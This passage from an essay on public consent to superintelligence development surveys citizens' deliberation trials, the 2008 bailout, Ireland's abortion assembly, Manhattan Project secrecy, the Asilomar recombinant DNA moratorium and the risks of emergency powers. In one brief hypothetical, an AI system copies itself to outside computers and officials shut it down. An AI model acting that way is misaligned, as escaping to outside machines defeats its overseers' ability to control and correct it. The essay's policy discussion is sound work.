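Later trials had similar limits. In a November 2025 forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if users could approve an action before it became final. The guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them.

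A month earlier, the same laboratory had consulted 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about Colorado's AI law. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for instance about jobs and housing, but not generative AI. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law (Rose 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

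The Swiss participants had more freedom, because they chose their own issues. They asked for a federal AI office and for limits on AI systems that make decisions autonomously, and they worried that AI was developing too fast for politics. In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents met over three weekends in spring 2026. They worked for about 40 hours, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and produced 35 recommendations. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they could consider whether the county government should use AI at all. This was a real choice about adopting a technology, but a county can't decide whether anybody builds it.

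None of these trials gave participants the power to stop a frontier developer. There is also little research on how arguments about human extinction affect people who hear them properly explained. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard, but people who go to an event about AI risk are not very representative of the country.

The missing trial would be easy enough to run. Several hundred people could spend two weekends considering whether developers should train more capable models, with an indefinite halt among the options. Writing a fair briefing would be harder, because informed people disagree about the danger as widely as Ball and Tegmark do. Participants would need to hear why, and some might reasonably conclude that the experts don't know, but they could still say how much uncertainty they would accept.

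Money shouldn't prevent it. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000.

### Congress in thirteen days

A legislature can act much faster than any of this if its leaders think they have to. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend up to $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The plan would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and American shares lost about $1.2 trillion that day. The Senate passed another version on 1 October, the House accepted it on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours.

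The rejection matters as much as the speed because it shows that Congress could refuse. Congress also improved the plan during the thirteen days. The final law released the money in stages, created a special inspector general and allowed some judicial review. But Congress spent some of the extra time adding unrelated tax breaks instead of scrutinizing the plan, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows.

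Consent given that quickly was not especially well informed. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of bank shares, although it had presented the plan to Congress mainly as a way to buy mortgage assets. The law allowed this, and buying shares may well have been the better policy, but many members had voted with a different plan in mind. The same could happen with an AI bill passed in a panic. For example, Congress could approve emergency powers to secure data centres, and a president could use those powers to start a crash project.

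A month later, at the general election on 4 November, voters could punish members who had voted for the rescue, and a later Congress could change the law. After a vote to build superintelligence, there might be no chance to punish members or reverse the decision.

The 2008 rescue therefore disproves the claim that legislatures are always too slow, but it doesn't show that Congress would be fast enough on AI. Members could watch share prices fall while they argued. Congress also faced a visible emergency after the attacks of September 2001, and it authorised military force within three days. But an AI company might be close to losing control of a system without any visible sign. Frazier (2026) complains in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that Congress had still not strengthened the federal cybersecurity agency after Anthropic's Mythos model made the danger of AI hacking plain.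 In such cases, the main obstacle is not procedure but getting members to agree that there is an emergency.

### Ireland in twenty-two months

Ireland took a much slower route on abortion. Its parliament agreed in July 2016 to set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a Supreme Court judge as chair. The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law. In the final ballot, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations until December. On 25 May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

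The assembly met on abortion for about ten days of those 22 months. Most of the rest went on recruitment, other business, the committee's work, legislation and the campaign. The government could have saved some of that time, for instance by having the committee work while the assembly was still meeting. Cutting time from the campaign would have been riskier, because that was when the rest of the public could hear the arguments and make up their minds.

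Ireland also had a head start. Voters had put the ban into the constitution in 1983 and argued about it for the next 35 years, so most people already knew what was at stake. Few people have thought about superintelligence for that long. But many Irish voters had religious convictions about the question, and opinion on AI may be easier to change. The Irish timetable is therefore only a rough guide.

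One country's referendum could not provide consent for the rest of the world. Landemore proposes a global assembly partly for this reason. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five designs for one, including a design in which citizens would review the results of AI summits. Nobody knows how to hold a world referendum, so a global assembly could meet sooner, but it would still need governments to enforce its decision.

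### Keeping a council ready

Much of the delay comes from starting afresh each time. Frazier wants a permanent body, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but would have to train a model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. If capabilities changed, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could call the council back to consider amendments.

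Members who had already studied AI for three months could probably answer a new question after a weekend or two. But the council would be ready only if Congress or a president had created it in advance. Frazier's design also provides only a weak form of consent. Members have to pick three constitutions and can't reject them all, and a company that doesn't need government customers can carry on as before. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the companies would help to educate the people judging them. The council would meet early only if a federal agency asked it to.

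Most of these problems could be fixed. The council could be allowed to choose none of the options, hire its own advisers and decide when to meet. Congress could also ask it whether to allow a particular kind of training. Lobbying would be harder to prevent. Companies would know the names of the 100 members and have two years to befriend them, which would make the council much easier to lobby than a jury that meets for two weekends.

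Some people hope that AI will speed up deliberation. Frazier mentions the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a large group might agree on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that deliberative bodies first need trained staff, standards for transparency and protection for minority views, and that these matter more for now than better AI. A frontier developer would also have a clear conflict of interest if its model summarised the public's objections to frontier developers.

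The table compares the main routes. The last column is a judgment of how each would perform if work began now, except that it assumes the standing council already exists.

| Route | Time needed | Number consulted | Information given | Binding force | Deadline it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law, as in 2008 | 13 days | 535 members of Congress | Official briefings and hurried debate | Full legal force | Weeks |
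| Standing council, adapted from Frazier | One or two weekends, after a three-month briefing | 100 | Extensive | Conditions on federal contracts, unless Congress adds more | Weeks |
| Online voting, as in Huang and colleagues | Under an hour each, plus recruitment and analysis | 1,002 | Instructions and sample statements | None | Weeks or months |
| Deliberative poll, as in Chang and colleagues | One weekend, plus preparation | 1,545 in four countries | Briefing, discussion and expert answers | None | Months |
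| Citizens' assembly, as in Switzerland or Snohomish | Two or three weekends, plus preparation | 29 to 40 | Several days of learning and discussion | Advisory | Months |
| Assembly and referendum, as in Ireland | 22 months | 99, then about 2.2 million voters | Five weekends for members, a public campaign for voters | Constitutional change | Years |

If Congress has "maybe a year", as Geoffrey Hinton estimates, it doesn't have time for a process as long as Ireland's, but it does have time for a deliberative poll followed by a vote. Organisers might need three or four months to recruit participants, prepare the briefing and publish the results. Congress could debate a bill in the meantime and vote on it once members had seen what informed citizens thought. This would be much better than relying on a chief executive's guess about what the public would have wanted, though not everyone would have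 consented.

No form of consultation is fast enough for a decision due within hours. Amodei told Patel he worried that the most consequential decision of all might reach him as a half-page memo, with two minutes to choose between options. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, and another could review afterwards whether they had kept within those limits. It argues that citizens shouldn't diagnose a technical failure or manage the response, because they lack the expertise and some of the information may be dangerous to share.

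An assembly might agree, for example, that officials could shut down a system that was copying itself to outside computers, but would need a vote in Congress before training a more powerful one in response. If Congress put those limits into law, officials could act within minutes on consent that the public's representatives had given months earlier. The limits wouldn't cover every emergency, and a frightened government might break them. But it would know it was breaking them, and the people reviewing its conduct would have a definite standard to judge it by.

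## Two historical cases: the atomic bomb and recombinant DNA

Nobody had set such limits when a small group of American officials decided, during the Second World War, to build an atomic bomb. They worked in secret, and nearly everyone else learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. About thirty years later, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They published their request in scientific journals, though the public had given them no authority to decide. People who want a crash programme for superintelligence often call for a new Manhattan Project, and people who want a pause often cite the biologists. In both cases, the first decision is easier to defend than what followed.

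### Hiding the bomb from Congress

Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, officials thought Germany might already be ahead. Roosevelt left policy largely to five people, only one of whom, Vice President Henry Wallace, held elected office. A Department of Energy history lists the other four as Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

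A year later, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, recommended that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million. But he warned Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and proposed that Roosevelt spend the money at his own discretion. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, finds a second motive in Bush's correspondence: Bush doubted that any committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. This motive is harder to excuse than the need for secrecy, because consent requires a committee that can refuse. Members would also have had reason to hesitate, since the project ended up costing about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

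Harry Truman came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project in 1943, when he was a senator chairing a committee that looked for waste in defence spending. The committee could issue subpoenas, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. That June it began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. It also says Truman didn't know the project existed until he became president in April 1945. Wellerstein disagrees, saying Truman had some idea of its purpose and even leaked it to a constituent. Either way, he knew too little to judge whether the money was well spent.

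By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could quietly take from other army budgets. Stimson and Bush briefed the leaders of the House in February, with Marshall there to impress them, and the leaders of the Senate in June. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight lawmakers knew, and that they got $800 million through Congress under the heading "expediting production". One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission before his briefing. Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone asked what the money was for. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who accuses her of making errors and presenting well-known facts as discoveries, though wartime documents support the main story.

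*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes the trouble Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, was having with Congress over the atomic bomb project in February 1945. The project employed about 120,000 people, so members kept hearing about it from constituents. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he didn't know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing, roads and factories, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". This would have let Engel review the spending without learning what the project was for.

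Secrecy kept the bomb project hidden from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who later worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, had been passing nuclear secrets to the Soviets since 1942. Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 still believed they had stopped any serious espionage. Their failure doesn't show that they could safely have told all of Congress. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Edmondson also recounts that House Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter and had to appeal to the reporter's patriotism to keep the story out of the papers.

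### After the German threat had gone

In August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave Marshall a new timetable, with a uranium bomb ready by 1 August 1945. According to a Department of Energy history, both men thought Germany might have surrendered by then, which made Japan the probable target. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had already favoured bombing the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because German scientists would learn more than Japanese ones from a bomb that failed to explode. Fear of Germany is therefore a much better explanation of why the project began than of how its leaders meant to use the bomb.

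That fear ended with Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In late November 1944 its scientists read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg, and concluded that Germany was far from having a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) also dates the end of Allied fears to this mission. If beating Hitler to the bomb was the reason for building it in secret, this was the time to ask Congress, or at least the seven leaders, whether to continue.

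Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, joined the atomic bomb project only because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit on moral grounds. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why the others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

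Officials also had careers to consider. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the mobilisation of the war economy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. The prospect of answering for the project gave officials a reason to finish it, since only a working bomb would justify the spending. Ratification relies on the same prospect to make leaders more careful. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in February that the project had spent $1.2 billion, so if the total was about $2 billion, stopping then could have saved roughly $800 million. Historians disagree about how much the worry about an investigation influenced anyone.

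The stated purpose changed as well. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April, Groves (1945) wrote that the bomb should help win the war sooner, with fewer American deaths, and that a continued American lead would improve the chances of world peace. These were serious reasons, since Japan had not surrendered and fighting in Asia was still killing huge numbers of people. But they were not the reasons the project had started, and Japan never had a bomb programme that could have won a race.

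Truman received a full briefing only on 25 April, in a meeting of about 45 minutes. Stimson then set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as scientists and officials, along with Byrnes, who had left the government and would soon be secretary of state. None of them held elected office. The committee also met executives from four companies working on the project. It recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

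Some of the scientists objected. On 11 June a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from the Allied nations. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would destroy other countries' trust in America and start an arms race. The committee also doubted that Americans would support being the first to use such a weapon on civilians if they knew what it did. It suggested that after a demonstration the government might use the bomb on Japan if Allied governments and the American public approved. Five days later the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in the political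 and military questions the bomb raised.

In July the laboratory's managers polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 46%, preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though respondents may have understood that phrase quite differently. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, collected 70 signatures, including his own, for a petition to Truman. The petitioners said the danger of a German atomic attack was over and asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Groves's office, and Truman probably never saw it.

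Even the president may not have understood what he was approving. In his journal for 25 July, Truman (1945) wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at military objectives, soldiers and sailors, "and not women and children". The same day, the army issued an order to bomb Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. Some readers see the entry as self-deception, while Wellerstein has argued that Truman really was confused. If Wellerstein is right, the only official with a national mandate approved a plan he had misunderstood.

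### Approval after Hiroshima

In a Gallup poll in mid-August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of using the new bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. In a Roper poll for *Fortune* magazine that autumn, 54% thought the United States had been right to use two bombs as it did, and another 23% wished it had quickly used more before Japan could surrender.

Gallup's result doesn't clearly answer Franck's doubts, because he was guessing what people would think if they understood the weapon and hadn't used it yet. The people Gallup asked were celebrating the end of a war, and most of what they knew about the bomb came from the officials who had built it. Stimson (1945), in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, called the project probably the greatest joint achievement of science, industry, labour and the military in history. Truman's announcement described Hiroshima as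 an important army base. *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that the central message of the Smyth Report, the official account published in August 1945, was that nuclear weapons were a force for good in American hands.

According to a National Security Archive document collection, some readers had second thoughts about the atomic bombings in 1946, when the *New Yorker* published John Hersey's account of six survivors. Approval fell slowly, and in 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans still thought the bombings were justified. Better information in advance might therefore have reduced support without ending it, but nobody can know because nobody asked the public beforehand.

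Congress had a more substantial choice. The War Department wanted a law that would have given military officers a large role in controlling atomic energy. Scientists from the project lobbied against it, and after months of hearings Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put a civilian commission in charge of the whole enterprise and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Congress could have chosen otherwise, for example by closing the laboratories.

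But Congress still didn't have all the facts. Britain had sent scientists to work on the bomb, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep sharing the results. Most members had never heard of the agreement when they passed the act, which stopped the sharing with Britain. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored it, later said there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement.

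The 1946 act therefore ratified part of what had happened. Elected representatives approved a permanent nuclear programme and changed who ran it, so its later work had a mandate that the wartime project lacked. They couldn't ratify the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the same way, because they had no power to reverse it, and neither they nor the voters showed any interest in punishing anyone. Polls showed that the bombing was popular, but a leader can also gain popularity by winning a war. When Congress voted, it also couldn't bring about a world without nuclear weapons on its own, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and it tested one in 1949.

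In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth recorded that a small group had directed the work on the bomb. But he ended by saying that the questions the work raised were political and social, and that the people should debate them and decide through their representatives. The report came out six days after Hiroshima, so the public could begin that debate only after the bomb had been used.

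### The biologists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg couldn't rule out harm, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simpler way to move genes into bacteria, and soon any good laboratory could do it.

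Berg and ten colleagues, backed by the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The signatories admitted that they had little evidence of the risks they feared and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most such work, to write safety rules.

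The scientists who called for a pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments had no power to enforce it, but as far as anyone knows, university researchers complied. This is impressive because any one of dozens of laboratories could have gone ahead alone, as in the unilateralist's curse. It helped that biologists knew one another, depended on the same few agencies and journals, and expected the pause to be short.

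In February 1975 about 150 people met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next. Most were molecular biologists, and many came from abroad. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Nobody represented laboratory cleaners, people living near the laboratories or the wider public. The subject was whether organisms carrying recombinant DNA might escape and make people ill. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings.

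On the third day the biologists were still arguing. Then the lawyers pointed out that anyone hurt by an escaped organism could sue, and that if scientists didn't regulate themselves, others would. The next morning nearly everyone voted for a statement that replaced most of the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the danger. For riskier work, researchers would also have to use bacteria so weakened that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The statement postponed the most dangerous experiments.

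The NIH turned this into formal guidelines on 23 June 1976, after a public hearing that February. The guidelines banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. They applied only to researchers with NIH funding, so a private company could legally ignore them.

### The Cambridge review board

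On the evening the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own scientists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with the university, wanted to ban such research in the city for two years. In July the council settled on a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, later extended, and asked a new body, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, for advice.

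The city manager picked eight residents for the board, four women and four men. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a physician, a nun from a local hospital and a philosopher of science, and none worked with recombinant DNA. They were not a random sample, so their views are weaker evidence of what the city thought than the results of a modern deliberation trial would be. But they had more time than most such panels get. They met about twice a week for four months, questioned scientists on both sides, and at one point had the two sides cross-examine each other as if in court.

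In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Researchers would have to train their staff, use more heavily weakened bacteria for P3 experiments, and check whether any organisms escaped. A city committee would oversee them. The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". In February the council put most of these recommendations into an ordinance and extended them to private companies, which the NIH had left out.

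The city took about seven months to get from the halt to the ordinance, almost exactly as long as the biologists had taken to get from their letter to Asilomar, so consulting ordinary people was no slower than consulting experts. It also didn't drive the technology away. Biotechnology companies moved to Cambridge in the following years, and some of their executives liked having clear rules that residents had already argued over. Harvard and MIT must have attracted the companies at least as much as the rules did.

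### Who set the terms

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and scientists alone had lifted it. Sheldon Krimsky, the philosopher on the Cambridge board, expanded on this criticism in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He argued that the organisers had limited the agenda to accidents, and so turned a question about what society wanted from genetic engineering into one about laboratory safety, which only they could answer. The biologists also had an interest in the result, because most wanted to get back to work and they feared what Congress might do if they couldn't agree.

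Berg and his defenders reply that nobody else could have acted in 1974. Few people outside the field knew that the experiments were possible, and a law might have taken years. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none of them. A meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings would probably have settled nothing. Voluntary rules were also easy to change. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as experiments showed that the dangers were smaller than the biologists had feared, whereas a statute might have kept needless restrictions in place for decades.

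The reply is convincing about the moratorium but less so about Asilomar. Scientists had to stop first and explain later, because experiments would have continued during any discussion. That reason no longer applied once they had stopped. The organisers had seven months before the meeting, and the eight residents on the Cambridge board later learned a lot in four months. The organisers could at least have asked the government to set up a similar panel to advise on whether, and on what terms, to resume the experiments.

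### Applying the tests

The Americans had good reason to hurry to build the bomb in 1942. Germany had excellent physicists, and the Americans couldn't see that its government had decided against a full-scale effort. But nobody had said in advance what evidence would show that the emergency was over, so when that evidence arrived, the project acquired new purposes. Katzke and Futerman's warning about racing applies less to 1942, when the rival was a genocidal state already at war, than to the later years, when the United States had no rival who could win. The biologists were under pressure because a technique was spreading, and that pressure favoured stopping.

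In both cases there was time to seek the agreement of informed representatives before the most important decisions. The bomb took more than three years to build, and Stimson needed only a couple of meetings to brief the congressional leaders. Secrecy was the obstacle, but he could have reduced it by giving a small committee the facts and the power to refuse further money, much like the committee Congress created in 1946. Briefing seven leaders was better than briefing none, but they heard about the bomb only in 1944, when the army was already building the plants, and their main task was to stop colleagues asking questions. The biologists would have defeated the moratorium's purpose by waiting for consent before starting it, but waiting for consent before resuming would have delayed research by a few more months.

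Expertise mattered a great deal in both cases. Voters could not have worked out how to make plutonium or which bacteria would die in a sewer. But the physicists who advised Stimson said that the decision to use the bomb wasn't a technical one, and when the Chicago scientists voted, most disagreed with the course the government took. In Cambridge, eight residents with no stake in the research accepted nearly all of the experts' safety rules, then noticed that the rules didn't cover private industry.

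The moratorium on recombinant DNA research was easy to reverse, and the scientists who called for it lifted most of it after seven months. It delayed some research, and James Watson, who had signed the letter proposing it, came to think it was a mistake. The United States could have stopped the Manhattan Project at any time until the summer of 1945 and lost only the money already spent, but the bombing of Hiroshima could not be undone. The decision to use the bomb therefore needed wider agreement more than any earlier decision in the project, yet elected representatives scrutinized it no more than they had the decision to begin.

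### How far the cases carry over

Two cases can't establish that secret projects go wrong or that voluntary pauses work. People remember the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb, and Asilomar because scientists kept their word. They mostly forget secret programmes that failed and appeals for restraint that everyone ignored.

Appeals to scientists for restraint are less reliable than Asilomar alone would suggest, as one forgotten case from fission research shows. In 1939 refugee physicists, including Szilard, asked colleagues to stop publishing research on fission so that Germany wouldn't learn from their results. A French team published anyway. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, American scientists also rejected the idea at first, and most withheld sensitive papers only after war had broken out and a committee had formed to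 persuade them.

Even Asilomar looks less successful when military research is considered. A few Soviet biologists attended, but around the same time their government was secretly breaching a treaty it had signed in 1972 by setting up an enormous biological weapons programme, which would use genetic engineering. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, and no promise made at the conference would have stopped the programme. A voluntary pause among AI companies could fail in the same way if it left out military programmes.

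Outcomes can also be a misleading guide to whether a decision was wise. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, but that doesn't mean it was foolish to check. Japan's surrender likewise doesn't show that the Franck Report was wrong to propose demonstrating the bomb first.

Both technologies were easier to contain than a superintelligence would be. An atomic bomb stays where its owners put it, and biologists could weaken their bacteria so that any that escaped would probably die. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a superintelligence harmless outside the laboratory. The biologists were also easier to regulate. In 1975 nearly all those who could do the dangerous experiments worked for universities and depended on public grants, so the NIH could easily turn their promise into a rule. Berg wrote in 2008 that another Asilomar would be much harder because so many biologists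 now worked for companies. Frontier AI developers are companies too, and their investors expect them to continue development.

The bomb's designers once faced a question much like the one about superintelligence. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found that it couldn't, and others later confirmed this with a wide margin of safety. A handful of physicists thus accepted a possible risk of human extinction without asking anyone outside the project. If anything makes that tolerable, it is that the physics was well understood and the risk was very nearly zero. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and the people building it disagree about how large the risk is.

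## What happens to power taken in an emergency

After the Second World War, Congress took the atomic programme away from the army and gave it to civilians, and the biologists lifted most of their own moratorium within seven months. Other leaders have kept emergency power for longer. In 1930, shortly after becoming president of the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for three decades.

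Emergencies are too common for most of them to end like that. In *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, with covid spreading, 99 countries were in a state of emergency. About nine in ten constitutions now provide for *emergency powers*, which give the executive extra authority during a declared crisis. These powers often allow a government to restrict movement, ban protests, censor the press or search homes without a warrant. A president who wanted to seize data centres, whether to shut them down or to start a crash project, would probably look for powers of this kind.

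### Sixty democracies

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate the health of democracy in their countries. Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, reports 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. Where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86% of the democracies eventually collapsed.

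The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The estimate is also somewhat unstable. In the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), it was 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. A leader deciding whether to declare an AI emergency should take seriously the finding that emergencies raise the risk, but not rely much on the size of the increase.

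Turkey is the main example. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed independent news outlets. He then changed the constitution to give the president more power. Some of this might have happened without the emergency, since Turkey had just been through a coup attempt and Erdoğan had been gathering power for years.

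### Symptom or cause

The main difficulty with all such studies is that a crisis can damage a democracy and also prompt its leader to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. This helps if poor countries tend to have both more emergencies and weaker democracies, but it can't do much to account for a leader who already meant to dismantle democracy and was waiting for an excuse. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the problem when they compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and also make it sicker.

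The kind of crisis seems to matter. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz finds that emergencies declared after natural disasters aren't associated with democratic decline, while those declared after man-made domestic events are. Bjørnskov and Voigt likewise find that civil liberties shrink further when a coup leads to an emergency. If declarations alone caused democratic decline, we would expect some decline after natural disasters too. Perhaps political crises themselves do most of the harm, or perhaps leaders gain more from an emergency when they have opponents to jail.

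Leaders can also help bring about a crisis. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, argues that strong emergency powers tempt them to do this, because a crisis lets them use those powers. To separate cause from effect, it predicts the strength of a country's emergency powers from how specific its constitution is, because drafting choices made long ago shouldn't depend on the country's current disputes.

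Bjørnskov and Voigt avoid part of the problem by studying natural disasters, which no government can cause in order to gain power. They compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, controlling for how many people each disaster affected. More people died in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers, even though those powers are meant to save lives. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for much of the difference. Governments in those countries also violated basic human rights more after serious disasters.

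However, the pattern was the same whether or not the government actually declared an emergency, so it is hard to blame the use of the powers. Even if earthquakes strike at random, the countries that wrote generous emergency clauses into their constitutions may simply have had worse governments. The finding still gives some reason to doubt that an executive with more power will handle a crisis better.

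Covid offered another comparison, because the same virus reached nearly every country within months and governments responded differently. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline. In Hungary, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely from 30 March 2020. It ended that emergency in June, but he declared another in November and one over the war in Ukraine in 2022. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how governments broke democratic standards during the pandemic. Data from the same research group gave no sign that governments that broke those standards saved more lives.

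An AI emergency would probably look more like a coup or a terrorist attack than a flood. People would argue about whether it was real, and the government declaring it might have helped cause it by racing to build superintelligence. The executive could also gain a great deal of power, and Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries take longer to return to normal when the executive has more to gain.

### Sixty words in September 2001

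A legislature can grant emergency authority for a narrow purpose, and presidents can later use it for others. The best American example is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate approved it 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1.

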